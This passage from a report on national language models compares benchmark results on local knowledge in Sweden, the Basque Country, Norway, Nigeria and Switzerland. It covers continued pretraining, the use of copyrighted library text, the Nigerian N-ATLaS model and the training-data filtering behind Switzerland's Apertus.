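| Model | Parameters (billions) | Asked in Swedish | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 27 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 12 | 19.0% | 20.4% |
| EuroLLM 9B (Europe) | 9 | 23.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 8 | 19.9% | 21.2% |
| AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 8 | 23.1% | 13.0% |

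EuroLLM and the AI Sweden model, both of which cover Swedish better, came within two points of Gemma 27B, a model three times their size. The scoring may have helped them, because a long answer has more chances to contain the right words, and Gemma tended to give shorter answers than EuroLLM. The original Llama got credit for saying that Sven-Göran Eriksson was a football coach, even though it then got some of his teams wrong. AI Sweden's model scored badly in English mainly because it kept answering in Swedish.

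In Swedish, the original Llama answered 257 questions correctly and AI Sweden's version answered 299. They had 165 correct answers in common, so the further training added 134 correct answers and lost 92. If the training had made no overall difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

The gains were mainly in facts about people little known abroad, such as Swedish television presenters and actors. Some losses are harder to explain. The original Llama correctly identified Slottskogen, a city park, as the start of the Gothenburg half marathon, but the Swedish version did not, though Swedish text surely mentions the race more often than English text does.

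Some of the 92 losses may not be forgotten facts. Of the questions that the original Llama got right in Swedish, the same model got only 59% right in English. Its recall of many facts was evidently unreliable before the new training, which could easily have changed those answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The same adapted model had shown no gain on Chae and colleagues' Norwegian exam questions, so the result of a before-and-after test may depend on whether the new text covers the facts in the test.

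### What a newspaper archive adds

A later Swedish study got a much larger gain with newspaper articles. For *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) started with 21.7 million articles dating back to 1991 from Bonnier News, the publisher where Borggren works. Removing duplicates and poor-quality text left 14.6 million articles, with 8.5 billion tokens. They then continued pretraining Mistral's Ministral 3 8B on a mixture of 70% these articles and 10% each of code, English and other Swedish text.

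They tried both full training, which adjusts all the model's parameters, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a much smaller set of added parameters. The scores below run from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect, so they are not comparable with the percentages Kunz reported for the same set of Swedish facts.

| Test | Before | After full training | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish facts (Kunz's questions) | 20.6 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
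| Swedish newspaper quizzes | 60.1 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| MMLU, translated into Swedish | 58.1 | 30.6 | 53.3 |

Training on newspaper text doubled the score on a test of Swedish facts. AI Sweden's older Llama model scored 23.5 on the same test, and GPT-SW3, an earlier model trained from scratch on Scandinavian text, scored 1.7.

The translated MMLU would have given the opposite impression, because its general exam questions mostly measure forgetting. Full training caused far more forgetting than LoRA but did not teach the model more Swedish facts. In an earlier trial with the 3-billion-parameter version, full training moved the parameters more than twice as far from their starting values as LoRA did.

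The 3-billion-parameter trials also showed that replay helps. Training on news articles alone lowered the average score on six newspaper tasks from 39.7 to 37.0. Adding code, English and other Swedish text as replay data raised it to 41.5. The other Swedish text helped particularly with quizzes, perhaps because it included Swedish Wikipedia, which contains facts that rarely appear in the news.

### Basque facts, asked in Basque and English

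Some of the Swedish gains may reflect a smaller language effect rather than new knowledge. Asking the questions in English as well helps separate the two, and *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) does this for Basque. It contains 4,756 trivia questions, about half on the Basque Country and half on subjects of wider interest, which professionals translated from Basque into English. One local question is which Biscayan town is associated with dynamite (Galdakao), and one global question is when the Titanic museum in Belfast opened (2012). Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 33%.

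The team compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a family of models built by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on Basque. The models are now old, but Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1:

| Model | Local questions in Basque | Local questions in English | Global questions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 37.4% | 49.2% | 77.7% |
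| with Basque training | 64.9% | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 50.5% | 77.5% |
| with Basque training | 65.2% | 62.0% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 57.0% | 85.5% |
| with Basque training | 77.7% | 74.7% | 88.5% |

Training Llama 2 70B on Basque text raised its score on local questions by 13 points when they were asked in English. After correcting for guessing, that means it could answer about 44% of them, up from 24%. Llama was already good at English, so this gain must come from new knowledge. When the questions were asked in Basque, the gain was 27 points, presumably because the training also improved its Basque.

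Llama 2 lost some general knowledge in exchange. The 70-billion-parameter version scored four points lower on global questions in English, and the smallest, with 7 billion, scored 11 points lower. The Llama 3.1 versions dropped very little or improved. Sainz and colleagues had included English instructions in the training mixture, which probably helped prevent forgetting.

For local questions in Basque, training on Basque text helped Llama more than a large increase in size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama with Basque training scored 12 points higher on these questions than the original 70-billion-parameter Llama. On global questions, the larger model was still well ahead.

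Sainz and colleagues also found that text written by Basque speakers improved the model's knowledge of the Basque Country, while translated text improved only its grammar. One version of the 8-billion-parameter model was trained only on instructions and answers machine-translated into Basque. Its score rose from 70% to 84% on a grammar test but slipped from 45% to 43% on local questions. Another version, trained on 4.3 million ordinary Basque documents, including news and Wikipedia, scored 66% on local questions.

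Adaptation does not make up for a weak base model on every task. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Latxa improved on Llama 3.1 in Basque but did no better overall than general models of similar size from Google and Mistral. The tests covered skills such as reading and translation more than local facts.

### What Norway's national library added

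The Basque and Swedish teams worked mostly with text from the web or from one publisher. A state can offer much more text. Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit copies of their work with the National Library, which has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. Much of this has never been on the open web, so a foreign company would struggle to collect it.

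In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights-holders told the government they wanted compensation if developers used their material to train language models. The culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much training on that material improved a model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiment, called Mímir.

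The team built two collections of text. The base collection had 40 billion words from the web, public documents, and books and newspapers that it was free to use. The extended collection had 82 billion words, including 18 billion from copyrighted books and 9 billion from copyrighted newspapers. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each collection, for the same number of steps, and then did the same starting from Mistral 7B, whose training text was mostly English.

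| Skill tested | From scratch, base / extended | From Mistral, base / extended | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 38.3 / 47.6 | 49.5 / 48.5 | 31.5 |
| Summarising | 32.5 / 41.0 | 35.9 / 36.1 | 10.1 |
| Judging the tone of reviews | 69.5 / 77.1 | 88.2 / 86.6 | 88.4 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 / 43.4 | 53.3 / 51.5 | 58.9 |
| Common sense | 39.9 / 41.3 | 48.0 / 49.3 | 36.0 |
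| Reading comprehension | 38.0 / 39.4 | 52.5 / 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Varied, readable writing | 59.7 / 60.9 | 60.5 / 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Translation | 41.6 / 40.2 | 41.1 / 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 / 51.0 | 51.3 / 54.6 | 64.9 |

For the models trained from scratch, the extended collection helped most with Norwegian grammar and usage, with summarising, and with judging reviews. World knowledge scores rose by only 2.3 points, and scores for translation, fairness and truthfulness fell slightly.

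Even the small gain in world knowledge may not come from the library. To keep the proportions of languages similar, the team also added more foreign text to the extended collection, which contained nearly three times as many words from Wikipedia as the base collection.

A second experiment better isolated the effect of the copyrighted text. The team trained the base model further on nine selections of text. Newspapers raised its Norwegian language score from 38.3 to 58.2, but its world knowledge score only from 41.1 to 41.6. Fiction lowered the average across all skills by 1.4%, although it made the model's writing more varied. Nonfiction and newspapers together raised the average by 6.5%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the base model in the comparison had not received the extra training.

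However, Mímir is a weak test of local knowledge. Its world knowledge score combines quizzes from NRK, the public broadcaster, with a set of general science questions. Training on library books could have given the model many facts about Norwegian villages and institutions that neither test covers.

When training started from Mistral, the benefit of the copyrighted material almost disappeared. Adding it lowered the world knowledge score by nearly two points, and both Norwegian versions scored below the original Mistral. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already learned from so much text that more made little difference, or its undisclosed training data already contained similar material. Forgetting could explain the drop in world knowledge from the original Mistral.

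Basque text, by contrast, greatly improved Llama's local knowledge. The questions in the Basque benchmark are specifically about the Basque Country, which probably explains much of the difference. Llama had also seen very little Basque beforehand, whereas the Norwegian comparison measures the effect of adding copyrighted text to a collection that already contains billions of words of Norwegian.

### Whether publishers agreed

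The rights-holder organisations consented to Mímir as a research project. Norwegian law also has provisions for research on language technology and data mining. The library made separate agreements with NRK, the television channel TV 2, and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted for paywalled articles and poorly scanned material. But not all individual authors had agreed, and the team promised not to release any model trained on the copyrighted collection.

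The team had planned to release the base models, because earlier agreements allowed it to redistribute everything in them. When some rights-holders saw the results, they demanded that the library reinterpret those agreements. The team then removed about a billion words of newspaper text, trained new models and released those instead. The new models performed about as well as the old ones.

A national library can therefore own the text and still not have permission to release a model trained on it for public use. Bonnier News faced fewer obstacles because it used its own archive, but it has not released the articles or the models, for business and legal reasons. It plans to use the models as editorial tools. A government that wants a public model with the same knowledge would have to negotiate and probably pay. The Norwegian results give publishers of newspapers and nonfiction a stronger case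 for payment than they give publishers of novels, at least on the skills that Mímir tested.

### How close local text brings a model to the frontier

The Swedish and Basque experiments give good evidence that local text improves a model's knowledge of local facts when the model's size stays the same. They give much less evidence that the improvement is enough to match a frontier model. The two Swedish studies and Mímir didn't test one.

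The Basque study compared its adapted Llama 3.1 70B with leading models from 2024. On local questions in Basque, the adapted model scored 77.7%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-4o and 80.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On global questions, it trailed both. The team also had about 1,680 Basque speakers compare the models' answers to the speakers' own questions. They rated the adapted model's Basque about as highly as the other two models', but preferred the content of GPT-4o's answers.

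Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, but so have the open-weight models that a national project can start from. Basque text was at least as useful with Llama 3.1 as with the weaker Llama 2. For the 70-billion-parameter versions, the gain on local questions in English grew from 13 points to 18.

The remaining advantage may depend on how widely a fact is documented. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and asked it to supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25–33% of them. Obscure facts were only slightly less likely to be stored than popular ones, but much harder to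 recall.

If this also holds for Wikipedia's coverage of smaller countries, a national developer can teach a frontier model little about the facts recorded there, although extra repetition could make them easier to recall. Reasoning can also help with recall, and in Calderon and colleagues' tests it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Local newspapers, deposited books and archives can add more on region-embedded facts, which an encyclopaedia leaves out.

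## Nigerian statistics that no model knows well

Language models recall official statistics badly, even though most governments publish them for anyone to use, which makes them easier to obtain than old newspapers or copyrighted books. In November 2026, Afolabi and colleagues reported that eight models knew far fewer statistics about Nigeria than about Britain or the United States. One of the eight was N-ATLaS, a national model backed by the Nigerian government.

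### The same questions about three countries

Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote the 100 NaijaFacts questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, then translated them into English. Most are about population or health figures. The team asked each model every question in all five languages about Nigeria, the UK and the US, for a total of 1,500 questions per model. They used the nearest equivalent when a Nigerian question made no sense for the UK or the US.

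One question was about the age range of the women interviewed for Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, which was 15 to 49. All eight models got it right in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá.

The models gave short free answers. Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models in the test, graded them and accepted rounded figures. Every question named the country, so a national model gained nothing from assuming the right one. These are the average scores of the eight models:

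| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the models averaged about 50% on questions about the UK and US and 20% on questions about Nigeria, a knowledge effect of 30 points. Asking the Nigerian questions in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the average by another nine points, the language effect. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is a bigger problem than language.

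However, the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. Changing the language first takes the score on British and American questions from 50% to 27%, and changing the country then takes it to 11%. Calculated this way, language accounts for 23 points of the drop and knowledge for 16. Yorùbá reduces the number of correct answers by about the same proportion for all three countries, 44% for Nigeria and the UK and 47% for the US. The loss on Nigerian questions looks small in points because the models answered few of them correctly to begin with.

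Asked about Nigeria in Yorùbá, a model that handled Yorùbá as well as it does English would be right 20% of the time instead of 11%. A model that knew Nigeria as well as it does Britain, but still handled Yorùbá poorly, would be right about 27% of the time. Better knowledge of Nigeria would help more than better Yorùbá, but reaching 50% would take both.

### How fair the comparison is

Some of the UK and US answers may be easier to guess. Eight of the UK answers and nine of the US ones come from an international database on water and sanitation, where figures for rich countries are often close to 100%, so a model could get them right without having seen them. But these questions are too few to explain a gap of 30 points.

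The Nigerian answers also come from few sources. The report of the 2024 survey supplies 81 of the 100, so a model that had learned a few of its tables could answer many questions. That report came out in 2025, too late for some models' training data. Afolabi and colleagues doubt that this explains the low scores, because the models did about as well on the 2024 survey (8.6%) as on the 2006 census (9.2%). But only three questions draw on that census, too few to rule out that recent figures are harder.

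The models knew even fewer Nigerian figures than the main scores suggest. Eleven of the 100 Nigerian questions, such as what the abbreviation NPC stands for (National Population Commission), have answers that are not numbers. Across all models and languages, 60% of the answers to these questions were correct, compared with only about 10% for the other 89. The eleven questions therefore account for between six and seven of the roughly 15 correct answers that a model gave on average.

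### A small national model among much larger ones

Nigeria's communications ministry began working with Awarri, a startup in Lagos, on a national model in September 2024, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025). The ministry launched the model, N-ATLaS, a year later. The project's aim was mainly linguistic. An Awarri engineer gave the example of a farmer who asks in Hausa about planting maize and gets an answer without needing to read or know English. Thousands of Nigerians recorded speech for the project, which also produced speech-recognition models. It is unclear how much the government paid. Awarri rented computing power from Amazon and Google because Nigeria had no data centres suited to training large models.

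The text model is a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. NaijaFacts includes a second adaptation of the same model, AfroLlama, which Jacaranda Health trained on Yorùbá, Hausa, English and three languages from outside Nigeria.

| Model | Nigerian questions in English | Average in four Nigerian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (US) | 29% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 (US) | 28% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (US) | 28% | 24.0% |
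| Qwen3 235B (China) | 18% | 9.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 675B (France) | 17% | 6.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 15% | 11.0% |
| N-ATLaS 8B (Nigeria) | 15% | 9.2% |
| AfroLlama 8B | 11% | 4.5% |

With 100 questions, chance has a large effect on these scores. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For N-ATLaS in English, that is √(0.15 × 0.85/100), or 3.6 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from about 8% to 22%. Chance could easily produce the three-point gap to Qwen3. The 13-point gap to GPT-5.6 is 2.3 times its standard error of 5.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since so many questions share a source. But all the models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more precise.

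N-ATLaS trails the best American models but performs about as well as three much larger foreign models. In the four Nigerian languages, it and Qwen3 each gave 37 correct answers out of 400, although Qwen3 has about 30 times as many parameters.

This could mean that adaptation made up for a large difference in size. Another possible explanation is that none of these four models knows many Nigerian figures, and that their correct answers are mostly to the easier questions about names and abbreviations. Testing the original Llama 3 8B would help decide between these explanations, but Afolabi and colleagues did not include it, so the 15% could come entirely from Meta's pretraining.

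### What N-ATLaS learned from

The training data make a large gain in knowledge unlikely. Awarri Technologies' documentation for N-ATLaS-LLM describes about 392 million tokens of instructions and answers, with roughly 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. The Swedish team that doubled a model's score on local facts used more than 20 times as much text, nearly all of it original journalism.

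Some of Awarri's examples were existing ones translated into Nigerian languages by Google Translate or OpenAI's models. Others were synthetic text based on Nigerian sources such as the newspaper *Punch* and the BBC's Pidgin service. Translating a general question into Igbo adds no facts about Nigeria. In the Basque experiments, translated instructions improved a model's grammar but not its local knowledge.

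The documentation also shows a sample session that gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023. If that date is right for the base model, Llama could have learned the results of the 2024 survey only from the later instruction data. A model that gave the figures from an earlier survey would usually be marked wrong.

N-ATLaS is therefore weak evidence against national models. It shows that modest instruction training, partly on translations, does not teach a small model its country's statistics. Nobody has yet shown what continued pretraining on the statistics themselves would do.

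Afolabi and colleagues also point out that N-ATLaS did worst in Igbo (6%), although human judges had rated its Igbo well above its Yorùbá. It scored 8% in Yorùbá, a difference of two questions. Still, the ratings confirm that fluency is a poor guide to factual accuracy. Judges gave the model's English answers 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy, but it got 85% of the English questions about Nigerian statistics wrong.

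In July 2026, the mobile operators' association GSMA and the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched another language project, ATLAS Umoja AI (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). Awarri is a partner. According to GSMA, the participants will share expertise and datasets for African languages. Whether their models learn more about Africa will depend on what those datasets contain.

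### Why answering in English barely helps

A model might know a figure but struggle to express it in Yorùbá. To test this, the team asked the Nigerian questions again in the four Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell slightly for Hausa and Igbo. Most of the answers are numbers, so they required little writing in any language.

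The models knew some of the Nigerian facts they missed in Yorùbá, since the average rose from 11% to 20% when the question was in English too. They probably misunderstood the Yorùbá question or could not connect it to a fact they had learned in English. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know it.

The inference is more convincing for the 80% of answers that were wrong even in English. A model can store a fact that it fails to recall, as Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia, and NaijaFacts does not test for this. But a percentage deep in a survey report is repeated far less than a Wikipedia article, so the models may never have stored many of these figures.

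Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the format is the cause. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF files, whereas training text is mostly ordinary prose. How often a figure appears probably matters too. In the experiments with invented biographies, models that saw a fact 100 times among a lot of unrelated text stored very little. News stories may repeat Nigeria's fertility rate that often, but they are unlikely to do so for the share of households with a particular kind of toilet.

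### Do American models know America better?

On average, the three American models scored the same on American statistics as on British ones, although they should have done better on the American ones if developers' home countries mattered. Their US scores were one point higher, eight points lower and seven points higher than their British scores. They beat the French and Chinese models on Nigeria, with 28% against about 17% in English, but they also led on Britain and America, which suggests that they are more capable in general.

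This is a limited test of home advantage. At these scores, the difference between two sets of 100 questions has a standard error of more than six points, so the test could miss a five-point advantage. British statistics are also in English and well covered online, so an American model may know them almost as well as American ones. The test included no French or Chinese questions, so it could not measure a home advantage for Mistral, Qwen3 or Kimi.

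### Capitals and leaders, but not figures

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, the team wrote 118 to 125 English questions about each of Africa's 54 countries and put them to Claude Opus 5. Software took the reference answers to the statistical questions directly from databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys programme.

| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
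| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

The questions on culture and politics are about prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. English reference works cover these region-anchored facts well, and a national model could hardly improve on the scores for them. Total scores ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco. The score for Nigeria was 36%, slightly below the average of 40%, although Nigeria has the largest population in Africa. Only one model was tested, and it graded its own answers.

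*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers less prominent culture. Native speakers in 12 African countries wrote roughly 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about pictures of local life, in 15 African languages and English. Tonja, Anand and colleagues concluded that language was the main obstacle, the opposite of the NaijaFacts result. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the difference to subject matter, since the web covers everyday culture better than it covers survey tables.

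The two studies also measured different things. Tonja and colleagues measured how much models' scores fell when the questions were switched from English to an African language. Scores fell by 11 to 47 points on general tests of reasoning and knowledge, and by 2 to 20 points on the cultural questions. The team treated this smaller drop as the gap in cultural knowledge, but it is an effect of language, because the questions were the same in both languages. A gap in knowledge would show up as wrong answers to the English questions, and there were many of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 79% in English with four options to choose from but only 38% without them. The smaller open-weight models scored 9–24% without options.

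Some of those errors may come from misreading the picture, and newer models may do better. Even so, models seem to have learned far less about everyday African culture than the 96% for landmarks and similar facts suggests. A national model trained on good local text could improve on this.

### Figures about American counties

Models also have trouble with statistics about small places in the US. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Some were about official figures, such as a county's median household income, and answers within 2% were counted as correct. Others came from local news and Reddit discussions, such as a question about the year a research programme began monitoring a glacier in Montana (2005).

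The models date from 2024 and 2025. Answering from memory, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.8% of the figures and 52.5% of the other answers right. GPT-4.1 got 6.2% and 47.0%. American models answering in English about their own country were no better at county figures than the NaijaFacts models were at Nigerian ones. Part of the Nigerian problem must be a general difficulty with obscure numbers, but that can't explain all of it, because the models did much better on the national statistics of Britain and America.

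Web search had mixed effects:

| Model | Figures, without / with search | Other questions, without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% / 15.5% | 47.0% / 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% / 12.8% | 52.5% / 56.8% |

Search more than doubled GPT-4.1's score on figures but lowered its score on the other questions by 11 points, partly because it declined to answer more often. With search, Gemini improved by four points on the other questions and not at all on figures. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that number matches a comparison with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in the Korean search tests, web access helped only as far as the model could use it, and a general search may never reach a figure in a statistical database.

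### Looking the figures up

A more reliable method is to connect the model to a statistical agency's database. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the International Monetary Fund. The team found that ordinary chatbots, when asked for official figures, often gave numbers that were plausible but wrong. In the IMF's system, the language model only translates the user's question into a precise query, and the database returns the published number. The query can still be for the wrong series, which is one reason the team wants agencies to label their data more clearly. But the answers don't depend on figures the model has memorized, and they stay current when a new survey comes out.

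Nigeria has several tools that work with official information. A report from the country's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, NCAIR (2026), lists EdoDiDA, which lets people ask questions about Edo State's data in conversation, and Bimi, which explains public finances. The report does not say that either uses N-ATLaS. In May 2026, the ministry behind N-ATLaS launched GovGuide, a chatbot for government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. It runs on Meta's Llama models, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026).

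Poland uses its national model in a similar way. OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026) describes a chatbot in the government's app for citizens that uses the Polish model PLLuM to answer questions about public services. The same arrangement could work for statistics. A national model would need to understand citizens' questions in their own languages and turn them into correct queries. N-ATLaS's training was better suited to understanding such questions than to memorising survey tables.

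## Switzerland's Apertus and the cost of restricted training data

Nigeria adapted its model from Meta's Llama, so the training data included whatever text Meta had used. Switzerland trained its national model, Apertus, from scratch, and the developers left out web pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to use them. In 2026, Apertus scored far below foreign models on a large test of local knowledge. Most of the evidence points to causes other than the missing pages, although they are the obvious explanation.

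### A public model with public data

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) call the larger version the first fully open model of its size, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and inspect the training data and code. The team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English.

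Apertus was pretrained on less Swiss text than its origin suggests. The team collected about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss text, mostly court decisions, along with parliamentary records and pages from Swiss websites, but left this collection out of pretraining to keep it "as neutral as possible". Some of the same web pages were also in the general training text, but the model got no extra training on them.

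### How the team filtered the text

Most of the training text came from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, public collections of web pages. The team filtered them in four steps:

1. **Opt-outs.** Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. The team read this file, as it stood in January 2025, for the sites that supplied the most text: the top million in English and the top million in other languages. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team removed the blocked pages, including copies collected years before the block. This cost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others.
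2. **Personal data.** Software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers.
3. **Toxic text.** In nine languages, the team removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.
4. **Quality.** In 20 widely used languages, including German, French and Italian, the team kept only the best-rated 33% of documents, and later only the best 10%. It cut the smaller languages at random to keep the proportions between languages the same.

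The quality filter removed far more text than the opt-outs did. It favoured well-structured, informative pages, which may have preserved most of the widely documented facts. But such filters can also discard local facts, as Naver found with Korean web pages.

The team also changed the training method so that Apertus would not reproduce copyrighted text word for word. The "Goldfish" method ignores about 2% of tokens when it adjusts the model's parameters, and the 50 tokens before each one determine whether it is ignored. If a passage appears again, the method skips the same tokens, so the model never memorizes the whole passage. The model should still learn a fact that appears in several wordings, because different tokens are skipped in each, but there is a small chance that it will miss a fact that always appears in the same sentence.

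In trials with smaller amounts of text, models trained with and without this method did about equally well on general tests. But on MMLU, all of them scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so those trials could not have revealed a loss of exam knowledge.

### The developers' own test of Swiss facts

Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote SwitzerlandQA, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Switzerland in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh, the least spoken of the country's four national languages. The table compares scores on this test with scores on Global-MMLU, a set of general exam questions in 15 languages. All scores come from chat versions of the models.

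| Model | Swiss questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B (Switzerland) | 63.1% | 55.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B (Europe) | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (China) | 60.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (US) | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (US) | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (US) | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (China) | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | 67.2% | 62.7% |

On Swiss facts, Apertus had a slight lead among the small models, but its large version trailed Llama 3.3 by 7 points, Gemma by 4 and Qwen by 3. On general questions, the large version trailed all three by 13 to 15 points, so it did better on Swiss facts than its general ability would suggest.

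This pattern may have little to do with Apertus being Swiss, since EuroLLM, a multilingual European model with no special connection to Switzerland, shows it too. Both models probably benefit from training on a large share of text in European languages. Apertus may also benefit from the Romansh examples its developers used to train the chat version. When translating from standard Romansh into German, Apertus-70B scored 44.7 out of 100 for similarity to a human translation, compared with 35.6 for Llama 3.3.

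### What INCLUDE-2.0 measures

Romanou and colleagues tested Apertus on a much wider range of countries in INCLUDE-2.0, published in November 2026. The benchmark has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, drawn from exams in 86 countries. These are school and university exams, professional certification exams, and tests such as those for driving and marine licences. About 78% of the questions are newly collected rather than taken from public benchmarks.

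GPT-5.5 translated all the questions into English and sorted them into the four kinds, from region-agnostic to region-embedded. On a sample of 100 questions, its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about 80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 76% of the time.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the prompt names the country. These are average scores for questions in their original languages:

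| Model | All questions | Region-agnostic | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (US) | 79.7% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 77.5% | 78.7% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (US) | 67.3% | 70.9% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (US) | 54.5% | 56.7% | 45.3% |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | 38.5% | 41.4% | 32.2% |
| Apertus-8B (Switzerland) | 38.0% | 39.7% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (US) | 34.7% | 37.5% | 29.5% |

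Apertus-70B scored 16 points below Llama 3.1 70B overall, 13 points below it on region-embedded facts, and 15 points below it on region-agnostic questions, such as those about physics. The gap therefore reflects a general weakness more than a lack of local knowledge.

The result also doesn't measure how well Apertus knows Switzerland, because INCLUDE-2.0 has no Swiss questions. EPFL had said the new version would cover Swiss French, but the published French questions come only from France and Canada. The German ones come from Germany and the Italian ones from Italy. Every language counts equally towards the average, so 152 questions in Esan, a Nigerian language, have the same weight as 24,102 in Persian. An average weighted this way is a fair test of Apertus's aim to serve many languages.

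### Why Apertus scored so low

Apertus-8B beat Llama 3.1 8B on INCLUDE-2.0 by three points, both overall and on region-embedded facts. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus barely improved on the 8B version, while Llama gained 20 points from a similar increase in size. If Apertus's data rules were the main problem, they should have hurt the small model too. Restricted text could in principle hurt a large model more, because it has room for rarer facts, but the rules removed so little text that this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

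Training problems are a more likely cause. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that a tight schedule kept them from working out how to set the learning rate for models of different sizes. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Even before chat training, Apertus-70B scored only four points higher than Apertus-8B on MMLU, and two points lower on Swiss facts.

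The required answer format seems to have lowered the score further. Models taking INCLUDE-2.0 are supposed to answer with a letter inside a special tag. The scoring software also accepts several looser formats, but an answer with no recognisable letter gets zero. A model that would score 48% if all its answers were readable would score about 38% if a fifth of them were not. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not separate knowledge from the ability to follow instructions.

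An earlier comparison suggests that this mattered a lot for Apertus. Its developers had tested the same chat models, using simpler prompts and extra software to find the answers, on the first INCLUDE benchmark, which covers 44 languages, and on a trial set in 45 more. Averaged over the two sets, Apertus-70B scored 50% and Gemma 3 27B 57%. On INCLUDE-2.0, Apertus fell to 38.5% while Gemma rose to 60%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 21. The questions are not identical, but that would probably not lower one model's score so much while slightly raising the other's.

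The team has since released Apertus 1.5, which INCLUDE-2.0 did not test. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reported in July 2026 that the new version can handle images and audio and is better at using tools. The Swiss AI Initiative's project website, *Apertus*, also lists reasoning and better instruction following. If the answer format was a large part of the problem, the new version should score higher even if it knows no more facts.

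### What the opt-outs cost

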